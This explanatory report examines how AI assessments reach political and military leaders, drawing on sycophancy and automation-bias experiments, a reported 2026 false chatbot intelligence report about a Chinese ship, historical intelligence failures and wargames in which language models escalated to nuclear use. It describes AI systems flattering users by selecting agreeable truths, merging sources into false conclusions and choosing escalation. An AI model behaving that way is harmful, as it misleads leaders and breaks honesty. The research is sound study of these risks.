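Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often an ideally rational user became at least 99% sure of something false. This happened significantly more often than with no flattery, even when the chatbot flattered the user in only 10% of its replies. Limiting the chatbot to true statements and warning the user about sycophancy each reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A warned user was more likely to be misled by selected truths than by fabrications, because selection is harder to detect. Unlike the simulated user, a minister can also consult other sources, such as an ambassador.

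Powerful people are especially exposed to this kind of error. A president who asks "How soon could they attack?" reveals that he expects an attack. His staff know his opinions and may write them into a prompt, and a model that searches the news can find them in his speeches. Other people usually have friends or colleagues who tell them when they're wrong, but a president's subordinates may prefer not to. Chandra and colleagues note that writers often blame yes-men when very powerful people seem detached from reality.

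Asking staff to verify the chatbot's sources would not solve this, because every report in the example was true. Somebody would have to look for the reports it left out, and the leader may not want them to. Batista and Griffiths cite earlier research in which users rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to reuse the systems that gave them. A president with two systems to choose from could easily keep the one that agrees with him.

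The strength of the effect in politics is uncertain. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that a game about numbers has low stakes, and that people's political beliefs may be harder to shift. They add that the effect could also be stronger in politics, because developers train models to avoid giving offence on political topics.

### Readers who resist bad advice

Some readers are better than others at rejecting a wrong answer. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey.

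In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%, but the advice was right in many of those rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as AI background and practice scores. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when it was still in testing, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

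West Point teaches its cadets about AI, so training may explain the difference, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove this. The cadets were better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft compared with 52% for the public. They also took the test in 2025, when chatbots were familiar, while the public took it in 2022.

Readers can also reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups did this in about 45% of rounds. That figure is probably too high. Their total is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

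Algorithm aversion can still be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Teaching leaders only to distrust machines would make mistakes like this one more likely.

Rewards and feedback helped people tell good advice from bad. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were not simply more suspicious of all its advice.

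A minister has strong reasons to be right but seldom gets such prompt feedback. The experiment combined money with feedback, so it doesn't show whether either would have worked alone.

The way a system presents its answers also affects how much people rely on them. People in Rathi and colleagues' study relied less on answers that expressed doubt and most on plain answers such as "The answer is...", which give no indication of certainty. Models rarely express their confidence unless asked, so a chatbot's ordinary style may be the one that readers accept most easily. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are simplistic or demanding, and that designs that make users check an answer independently work better.

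More accurate systems can make readers less careful. A research review that Kahn and colleagues quote found that people made significantly more errors from automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If so, people who use the AI systems that now match top human forecasters will encounter fewer mistakes but be worse at catching them.

### What happens to analysts' own reasoning

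Even if a leader never uses a chatbot, his analysts may have relied on one. A June 2026 argument from within American intelligence is that generative AI changes how analysts think before they have any answer to check. Earlier tools gave analysts more data or faster searches but left the interpretation to them. A language model can frame the problem, suggest explanations and draft the argument, then do so again at every revision. The analyst gradually shifts from working out what the evidence means to judging the model's reasoning.

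Suppose an analyst asks why reservists have received call-up papers, and the model suggests an exercise, a bluff or an invasion. The analyst may weigh those three carefully and never think of a fourth, such as a purge of the officer corps. The draft would contain no false statement for a reviewer to find. Part of the same argument is that fluent text can give writers and readers an illusion of understanding, and that models may push analysts towards the most common interpretation. Junior analysts could also lose the conversations with mentors that teach them judgement.

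This warning is based on reasoning rather than an experiment. Defense One describes related research, including an Air Force Research Laboratory paper which found that language models can make people's thinking more alike. Morteza Dehghani, who co-wrote the paper, fears that models discourage the intuitive methods experienced analysts use to spot rare exceptions. However, the forecasters in *AI-augmented predictions* showed no consistent sign of thinking more alike.

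Military leaders share some of the concern. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on adapting its forces to new technology, told Defense One that people must remain able to critique what AI shows them. Asked about measures to keep users sharp, a former senior American military official who had worked on AI for combat said "maybe that hasn't been put in place" because of the rush to deploy the models.

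### What senior British officials wanted to know

The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned CETaS to find out how analysts should tell decision-makers about the uncertainty in AI-derived intelligence. Between June 2023 and January 2024, CETaS researchers held interviews and focus groups across government. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which senior officials responded to such intelligence in a fictional scenario.

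The officials wanted a high level of assurance about a system's performance and security before acting on its output. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain their causes. In the mobilisation example, they would more readily believe an AI finding that trains were moving towards the border than an AI explanation of why. They were also more willing to trust an AI finding when a source that did not use AI supported it, which is sensible as long as the two are independent.

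Officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and participants repeatedly said that decision-makers needed a basic understanding of AI before relying on it for important decisions. CETaS recommended a layered approach, with a main text everyone can understand and technical details available on request. It also proposed training for decision-makers and their staff, and short, optional briefings immediately before high-stakes meetings, where an expert could explain the system's limits while officials still had time to consider them.

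CETaS also asked PHIA, the British standards office, to standardise the terms for AI-related caveats and to set a threshold for telling readers that an assessment had used AI. PHIA has since published its 2025 guide to expressing uncertainty, but the guide's probability scale expresses only how likely an event is, so a minister can't learn from it whether a model chose the evidence.

These findings assume that the minister receives the model's output through an analyst. CETaS says the body producing an assessment remains responsible for evaluating the AI's accuracy and error rates. A minister who questions a chatbot directly takes on that responsibility, usually without the figures needed to carry it out.

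### From students and volunteers to leaders

None of these experiments tested a head of government. Horowitz and Kahn chose the general public partly because identifying aircraft is work for fairly junior military staff, not for "elites working in the White House". Their results are a better guide to the people who feed information into a direct channel than to the leader who reads it. The cadets are closer to the staff officers who write for generals, but they averaged 22 years old and had no professional experience judging intelligence.

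Experience could both help and harm a leader. Among Horowitz and Kahn's participants, those who did best in practice were the least likely to change their answers on AI advice. A president who is confident in his own judgement may likewise reject a chatbot's claim that contradicts him. But that confidence also means he has firm opinions, which a sycophantic system could reinforce. The aircraft test could not measure this effect because the advice did not depend on what participants had said.

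Staff could make up for a leader's weaknesses if they work independently. For example, an aide who finds a different answer in the archives may catch a mistake the president missed. But if the aide asks the same chatbot the same question in the president's words, the aide will probably get the same selection of facts.

The aircraft experiments also did not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Participants always saw an aircraft and gave their own answer before receiving any advice. A leader who depends on automatic alerts may not know there was a judgement to question if the system classifies the call-up of reservists as routine and sends no warning.

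## What has happened when analysis skipped the usual checks?

In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with a chatbot. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation. This is the closest any public case has come to a crisis started by a direct channel.

Governments skipped checks on analysis long before chatbots existed, and those cases are better documented. The KGB gave Soviet leaders a computer-generated measure of how vulnerable their country had become. A panel of outsiders challenged American estimates of Soviet strength, and a Pentagon office gave the White House its own analysis of Iraq. But the 2002 American estimate of Iraq's weapons went through the normal review and was also badly wrong.

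### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, a false report circulated across the US military, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The false report claimed that a Chinese vessel in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident on 18 September 2026.

All of CNN's sources are anonymous, and they did not all confirm every detail. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four people said the military had planned to intercept the ship. Two of the four said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. The story's most quoted words, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", come from one person.

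The analyst worked for Special Operations Command, which oversees American commando forces, and asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications from government databases and reached the wrong conclusion about the cargo.

At that point the analyst had a lead worth checking. The obvious check was to find the line in the manifest and the intercept that supposedly showed a nuclear purpose, then ask whether they described the same goods. The accounts don't record whether the analyst tried. This is harder than it sounds, because a chatbot that merges several sources can produce a claim that none of them contains. An officer who checks sources would ask where the claim that the cargo was nuclear came from, and it may not have come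 from any of them.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. Officers have good reason to trust that format when the people who write the report also check it, but a model can produce the format in seconds without the checks, and the reader sees no difference. If a line at the top had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo, commanders would have known which claim to test first.

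Finally, the analyst sent the report out. The case is therefore an example of the second degree of direct channel, in which a machine drafts and a person signs. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not have stopped the report, because a human was there at every step. It seems that no second person checked it. Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*, says that the analyst circulated the report without further verification, although the outlet was paraphrasing CNN and had no sources of its own. No account mentions an editor, a supervisor or another agency reviewing the text first.

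Officials caught the error just before the operation, when they "dug deeper into the report" and found that AI had helped to generate it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead credits a special operations analyst with catching it. This is probably a human error in summarising CNN's sentence, in which the analyst is the person who put the report together.

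Nobody has explained why the officials looked again. American forces may always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, which would mean the system has a working check, though a late one. Or one officer may have happened to have doubts, in which case the error was caught by luck. The prospect of a clash with China may also have made everyone more careful, and a false report about a less alarming target might then have got through. According to Torres, CNN's sources said that such AI errors were not isolated in the intelligence agencies, and several said that younger analysts tend to rely on the tools uncritically.

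CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how bad the mistake was. The chatbot might have confused an industrial pump with a similar one used in enriching uranium, as a tired specialist might, but inventing a nuclear shipment out of a cargo of furniture would be a different kind of failure. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. This may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Ornedo, 2026, *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Accounts also differ on where the analyst worked. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst in the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, in Hawaii, while ynet says only that the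 information came from there. None of the accounts says whether the defence secretary or the president ever saw the report.

The claim about a near-war is one person's judgement. China might have answered a boarding with force, or with an angry protest. In 1993 American officials said that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched the cargo in a Saudi port and found none. The officials had made this mistake without AI. The dispute embarrassed Washington and angered Beijing, but no fighting followed. It was slower and more public than the 2026 case, however, and both governments had time to agree on an inspection, whereas in 2026 the troops were getting ready to board during a war.

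The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. A defence official told Ornedo that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day and does not comment on specific intelligence reports. The official also said that the department remained committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). On the day the story appeared, President Trump announced that he was barring reporters from CNN and two other outlets from the White House over what he called fake news. He did not say whether this story was one of the reasons. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had no immediate comment.

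The Chinese government had also said nothing at first. Two days later, Shen Yi, a scholar at Fudan University, warned in the state-run *Global Times* of the risks of putting speed before verification (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

Three senior senators then demanded investigations, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). If the analyst's conversation with the chatbot was kept, an inspector general who read it could settle most of the open questions.

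### The school in Minab

The senators also asked about a February 2026 strike that hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab. It killed nearly 200 people, according to a newsletter's summary of their letter that Sommer (2026) reposted. Because the Pentagon was using AI to find targets in the same war, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school.

Early accounts blamed the people who maintained the target database for not updating it to show what the building had become. If so, the strike would have gone wrong in the same way without AI, since a commander with a paper file would have had the same old entry. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have helped if it had relied on that entry.

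Later accounts complicate this. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. The summary of the senators' letter says that commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that "AI-linked" databases were severely out of date. These accounts can all be true. People may have let the entry become outdated, somebody may have recorded the correction in the wrong place, and software may have moved the target along too fast for anyone to match the correction to the entry. There is no public proof that a model selected the school.

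Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He said targeting had declined as a career field over two decades while the military focused on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could barely find people for the work. The shortage of people to check targets therefore began well before language models arrived, but it is more dangerous when a tool produces thousands of targets.

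The analysis failed at different points in the two incidents. With the ship, the chatbot drew a false conclusion from raw information that may have been sound. In Minab, the information itself was apparently false. Labelling machine-written claims would have helped with the ship but not in Minab, where catching the error required comparing the file with a recent photograph.

### The KGB's computer

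In 1981 Soviet leaders ordered the KGB and military intelligence to look for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack, and it included a computer built to warn the leaders. Much of what outsiders know about the computer comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. The US government declassified it in 2015.

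According to the review, the KGB's computer used about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data to score the Soviet Union's overall strength relative to that of the United States, which was fixed at 100. Soviet officials felt reasonably safe with a score of 60 or more. At 40, they would consider their country dangerously inferior, because the Americans might be tempted to strike first. In 1984 the score was reportedly 45.

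A score of 45 depended on somebody's judgment about how much a year's steel output should count against a submarine, and different weights could have moved it to 55 or 35. No one could test the danger line at 40, because no country had ever launched a nuclear attack on a rival that could retaliate. An analyst who wrote "we are weaker than last year" would have invited questions about the reasons, but a falling number can discourage such questions because a leader can follow the trend without knowing what went into it.

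The computer came closer than most later systems to the fourth degree of direct channel, because its assessments went to the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country. It was not AI in the modern sense, since people chose its factors and it did not learn from examples.

The programme also relied on officers abroad, and here the failure is better documented. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for MI6, later described it in books he wrote with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow told its London officers to watch for signs such as lights burning late in government buildings and unusual drives for blood donors. Most officers did not believe an attack was coming, but they reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them and careers depended on compliance. Moscow took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

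The KGB's reports from London had no place to record doubt. They gave Moscow the number of lit windows but left out whether the person who counted them thought they meant anything, which a British source officer would have wanted to know.

The number of signs made matters worse. A later KGB catalogue, which historians found in East German files, listed 292 indicators. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of looking unusual in any given week for some innocent reason, such as cleaners working late. Then an average of about 15 (292 × 0.05) will look unusual each week even when no attack is planned. A leader who hears only about those 15 is likely to think, week after week, that an attack is near. An AI system that monitors thousands of indicators and reports the unusual ones would have the same fault unless it also reported how many looked normal.

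RYaN's bad reporting is well established, but its effect on Soviet decisions, and so the harm it did, is disputed. The advisory board thought that the Soviet leadership had been truly frightened in 1983, the year of a realistic NATO nuclear exercise called Able Archer, and that relations may have been "on a hair trigger". It criticised a 1984 American estimate, which had gone through full interagency review, for dismissing the danger too confidently. The historian Simon Miles disagrees, arguing in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) that RYaN was still rudimentary during the exercise and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack. Soviet leaders never ordered a strike because of the programme.

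### Team B

Leaders who distrust an agency can also ask outsiders to redo its work. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, approved an experiment that let three outside teams study the intelligence agencies' secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces. Two teams examined air defences and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, examined Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

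Pipes and his colleagues concluded that the agencies had underestimated the threat. They argued that CIA analysts counted missiles carefully but assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. A Senate committee that reviewed the affair in 1978 accepted that the official estimates had weaknesses, but it also found that Team B represented only one segment of opinion. The organisers had chosen its members because they took a darker view of Soviet aims than the CIA.

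Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235, according to Anne Hessing Cahn's *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment* (1993). The team also had no evidence that Soviet forces had a system for finding submarines without listening for them. But because the Soviet Union had worked on the problem for so long, the team suggested that some such systems might already be in service and had escaped notice. By that reasoning, a lack of evidence for a weapon points to a threat just as evidence would.

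Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat who had worked on Soviet estimates, later concluded that Team B's corrections on specific points were wrong and always made the danger look larger. The CIA's own later review found that it and other intelligence agencies had also repeatedly overestimated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. An outside check that leaned towards optimism might have improved those estimates, but Team B pushed them even higher.

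The team had access to the secrets and met CIA analysts to argue its case, so its main fault was its choice of members. A leader who picks an AI system because its conclusions match his suspicions would be making the same mistake.

### The Pentagon's Iraq briefings

After the attacks of September 2001, a small group in Under Secretary Douglas Feith's policy office at the Pentagon searched old intelligence reports for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Policy offices use intelligence but do not normally produce it. The group thought the CIA had dismissed too much of the evidence, and in the summer of 2002 it turned its findings into a briefing.

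The Defense Department's inspector general examined the episode in *Review of the Pre-Iraqi War Activities of the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy* (2007). Feith's staff briefed the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, in August 2002 and the CIA's director, George Tenet, a week later. In September they briefed senior White House staff, including the deputy national security adviser and the vice president's chief of staff. The briefing described Iraq's relationship with al-Qaeda as far closer than the intelligence agencies judged it. It listed as a known contact a meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and Mohamed Atta, who led the September 2001 hijackers. The agencies had been unable to confirm that meeting, and the 9/11 Commission later found that the evidence did not support it.

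The White House also saw a slide about "fundamental problems" in how the agencies assessed the evidence. Feith's staff had left this slide out of the version for Tenet. The omission removed the most useful check available, because Tenet's analysts had no chance to answer the criticism and the White House heard it without their response.

The inspector general found nothing illegal or unauthorised, because Feith's superiors had asked for the work. But he called it inappropriate because the briefing was in effect an intelligence assessment and did not clearly show where it differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith rejected this, saying that his staff had criticised intelligence rather than produced it, and that officials should question what the CIA tells them.

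Feith is right that leaders need people who challenge the agencies, and the agencies badly needed challenging about Iraq in 2002. But White House officials who heard the challenge also needed to know that most specialists disagreed with it, and why. A chatbot that picks evidence to fit a minister's question can also leave out specialists' disagreement and their reasons for it.

It is hard to say how much the briefings mattered. The administration based its public case for war mainly on Iraq's weapons, and it had a document on those weapons that the agencies had fully reviewed.

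### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, senators who were about to vote on the Iraq war asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the American intelligence agencies' most formal joint assessment. Such estimates often take months, but the agencies completed this one in about three weeks. It went through the usual steps: the National Intelligence Council oversaw the drafting, agency representatives met to agree the text, and the agencies' heads approved it. The estimate said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

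After the invasion of Iraq, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that most of the intelligence agencies' key judgements overstated the evidence or had no support in it. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons.

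Several checks failed together. The claim about mobile biological laboratories relied heavily on Curveball, the source who had invented his reports. German intelligence controlled access to him, and some CIA officers had doubts that the estimate's readers were not told about. Because Iraq had hidden weapons programmes before, analysts treated missing evidence as a sign of good concealment, much as Team B had done with the submarines. Review by many agencies helped little, because they all shared that assumption and relied on many of the same sources.

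One part of the process did work, because the estimate included two objections that proved right. The State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case for a revived nuclear programme. It also agreed with specialists at the Energy Department that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not for enriching uranium. But few members of Congress read far enough into the full text to find these objections, and the public version hid much of the disagreement.

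The Robb–Silberman commission found that the President's Daily Briefs on Iraq had been more alarmist and less nuanced than the National Intelligence Estimate. Their headlines and repetition made it seem that many separate sources had confirmed the claims, when there were few. Comparisons between chatbots and the President's Daily Brief should take into account that the brief can also fail in this way.

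It is fairer to count the 2002 estimate as a product of the normal vetting process than to treat it as an exception. Defenders of vetting may argue, with some truth, that three weeks was too short for the agencies to vet it properly. But the normal process often has to work in a hurry because leaders want answers before they decide, and if every vetted assessment that failed were reclassified as improperly vetted, no failure could ever count against vetting.

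### What a handful of cases can prove

In most of these cases, someone already had the right information or a well-founded doubt. The KGB's London officers did not believe in the attack, the CIA doubted the Prague meeting, and the State Department doubted the nuclear programme. In Minab there was reportedly a note. The people who acted, or might have acted, either did not receive the doubt or gave it too little weight. This suggests that a decision-maker gains more from learning who disagrees, and why, than from getting another confident answer. But hindsight makes this pattern look stronger than it is, because someone in a large organisation doubts almost every conclusion, and investigators look for the person who turned out to be right.

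Most of the errors also exaggerated a threat. Unreviewed analysis may tend to be alarmist, or alarming mistakes may only be noticed more often because governments act on them. A false reassurance may go unnoticed unless disaster follows.

During the Cuban missile crisis, an alarming judgement that had not been through the usual review turned out to be correct. In August 1962 John McCone, the CIA's director, told President Kennedy he suspected that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the air-defence missiles arriving there must be meant to protect something valuable. His own analysts disagreed, and on 19 September the agencies' joint estimate judged such a move unlikely. Photographs taken in October proved McCone right. With this case and the coup warning that the elder Bush received in 1991, there are examples of both reviewed and unreviewed analysis being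 right, and of both being wrong.

| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the normal review | Warning of a Soviet coup, 1991 | Estimate on missiles in Cuba, 1962; estimate of Iraq's weapons, 2002 |
| Skipped some of it | McCone's suspicion about Cuba, 1962 | Team B's bomber forecast, 1976; Pentagon briefing on Iraq, 2002; report on the Chinese ship, 2026 |

This table does not show how often reviewed and unreviewed analysis fail, because the famous cases are the ones someone investigated, and investigators do not choose cases at random. For example, a government might produce 1,000 reviewed and 1,000 unreviewed reports, with 50 mistakes (5%) in each group, so that review makes no difference. If half of the unreviewed mistakes lead to a public inquiry, because there is an obvious person to blame, but only a tenth of the reviewed ones do, the public will hear of 25 unreviewed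 failures and five reviewed ones. Unreviewed reports will then seem five times as dangerous, even though they are equally reliable. The bias could also run the other way, since a false report that one aide gives a president in private may never come to light.

The cases still show how errors get through. A standard format can hide a guess, a number can hide the choices behind it, and a briefing can leave out the people who disagree. Each of these has happened at least once, so a government that opens a direct channel has reason to prepare for them. To learn how often they happen, it would have to count the AI-assisted reports its agencies send out, how many later prove false, and how many a second reader stops in time. CNN's sources said the mistake about the ship was not isolated, but without those counts nobody can tell how common such mistakes are.

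## How could a wrong AI assessment make a crisis worse?

A wrong assessment makes a crisis worse when it leads a decision-maker to take a step that the real odds would not justify. Even moderate overconfidence can reverse a close decision, and a crisis leaves less time to notice the error. In simulated crises run by researchers, AI models often chose escalation, meaning steps that raise the level of a conflict, from threats up to the use of nuclear weapons. But in most of these simulations the model was the leader, so they are weaker evidence of what happens when a human leader reads a model's assessment.

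### Rare threats and false alarms

In a hypothetical example, a navy watches 100,000 ships, and one in 1,000 carries illicit cargo. An AI system flags 95% of the ships that carry it and 2% of those that don't.

| | Ships | Ships the system flags |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying illicit cargo | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged ships, or about 4.5%, are smuggling. A commander who hears that the system catches 95% of smugglers may wrongly assume that a flagged ship is 95% likely to be smuggling.

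His mistake is to ignore the base rate, which is how common illicit cargo is before anyone looks. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every guilty ship, only 4.8% of the ships it flagged would be guilty. If detection stayed the same but the false alarm rate fell from 2% to 0.1%, 49% of the flagged ships would be guilty.

The flag is still useful because it raises the chance of illicit cargo from 0.1% to 4.5%. That is a good reason to read the ship's manifest, but not to send armed men aboard. A flag is more likely to be correct when the navy already has grounds for suspicion. If one in ten ships in a group carried illicit cargo, the same system would be correct for about 84% of the ships it flagged. Parts for a nuclear weapons programme are surely rarer than one cargo in 1,000, so the chatbot's claim about the Chinese ship in 2026 needed a lot of other evidence.

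### How a modest error reverses a decision

A decision-maker also has to weigh the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of missing a real threat. If he acts, he pays F only when the threat is false, so acting costs (1 − p)F on average. If he waits, he pays M only when the threat is real, so waiting costs pM on average. Acting is the better choice when:

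(1 − p)F < pM, which means p > F / (F + M)

These harm values are invented too. Boarding a rival power's innocent ship has a harm of 4, because the rival may retaliate. Letting a guilty ship pass has a harm of 1, because the navy may still stop the cargo later. The threshold for boarding is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The evidence justifies a probability of 0.6, but an overconfident system reports 0.9.

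| Probability that the cargo is illicit | Average cost of boarding | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (justified) | 1.6 | 0.6 | Wait |
| 0.9 (reported) | 0.4 | 0.9 | Board |

The leader boards the ship because he expects an average loss of 0.4, compared with 0.6 for waiting. His reasoning is correct, but the system's estimate is wrong, and the real average loss from boarding is 1.6. Had the system reported a probability of 0.75, it would still have been overconfident, but he would have waited and the error would have done no harm. A system's average accuracy is therefore of little use in judging this danger unless somebody also knows the threshold at which the leader would board.

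Overconfidence on this scale is plausible, at least for a model without access to news. On KalshiBench, GPT-5.2 was right less than 80% of the time when it gave an answer with more than 90% confidence.

Underconfidence can be just as harmful when missing a real attack is worse than a false alarm. Suppose that needlessly moving aircraft out of range of a surprise attack does 1 unit of harm and losing them on the runway does 4. The threshold for moving them falls to a 0.2 probability of attack. If the evidence justifies a probability of 0.3 but the system reports 0.1, the aircraft stay where they are when they should be moved.

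### What a crisis changes

Leaders can usually take a third option and check first. Suppose a check would settle whether the cargo is illicit, and the only harm it does is through delay. At the justified probability of 0.6, the best choice without a check has an expected harm of 0.6, so a check is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. At the reported 0.9, boarding seems to have an expected harm of only 0.4, so a check seems worthwhile only if the delay does less harm than 0.4. At a reported 0.99, that limit falls to 0.04. A more overconfident report therefore makes checking seem less worthwhile. A crisis adds to the problem by making delay more harmful, for example because the ship will soon reach port.

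A commander may also mistake repetition for confirmation. A single machine-made claim may reach him in an intelligence report, then in a staff summary, and then from an ally who received the same report. In the shipping example, each independent flag multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5. If three systems with independent errors all flagged a ship, the chance that it was guilty would rise from 4.5% after the first flag to 69% after the second and 99% after the third. If the commander has heard about one flag three times, the chance is still 4.5%. He cannot tell the two cases apart unless he knows where each report originated. Moscow made a similar mistake with RYaN when it asked for reports and then treated them as confirmation.

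Rival states may also use similar models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model treats each new call-up of troops as three times as likely if the other side plans to attack than if it doesn't. State A puts the chance of an attack by State B at 10%. B calls up some reservists, and A's estimate rises to 25%. A responds with its own call-up, which raises the estimate from B's copy of the model in the same way, and B calls up more. A's estimate reaches 50% after B's second call-up and 75% after its third, although B has only been reacting to A. B would have made the same moves out of fear as it would if it planned to attack, so they should have changed A's estimate very little.

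The political scientist Robert Jervis described in the 1970s how people fall into such spirals without software. An analyst in either capital could point out that the other side is reacting, but two governments that rely on the same model may both miss this.

It is uncertain how far different models share such habits. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same crisis exercises as groups of students at American universities. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.39 when the students were included. That gap is too small to support much worry about models as a class. There would be more reason to worry if two states used the same model.

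People who know that a rival is using AI can also struggle to interpret the rival's actions. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe an exercise at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in which technology and regional experts worked through an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. In one scenario, they had intelligence that China had replaced people with an AI system in part of its decision-making. They found China's intentions very hard to interpret, because an aggressive move could be deliberate or the result of a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh expect officials to assume that such a move is deliberate. They cite an experiment by Michael Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate for an accidental killing by an AI-enabled weapon than for one by a human operator.

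### Models in command

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues created eight imaginary nations and had one language model run all of them. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and with no clear pattern. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

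Those models are now obsolete, and one of them had not received the usual safety training. But Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 later models, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The two sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ.

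At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. Eight of the available actions involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.

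The rules of the game explain part of this. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded would usually have lost territory. Human players might also have learned not to concede, but Payne did not test any. The game also included random accidents that turned a nuclear-level action into a more extreme one. A model's action reached all-out nuclear war three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and an accident escalated it. In the third, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

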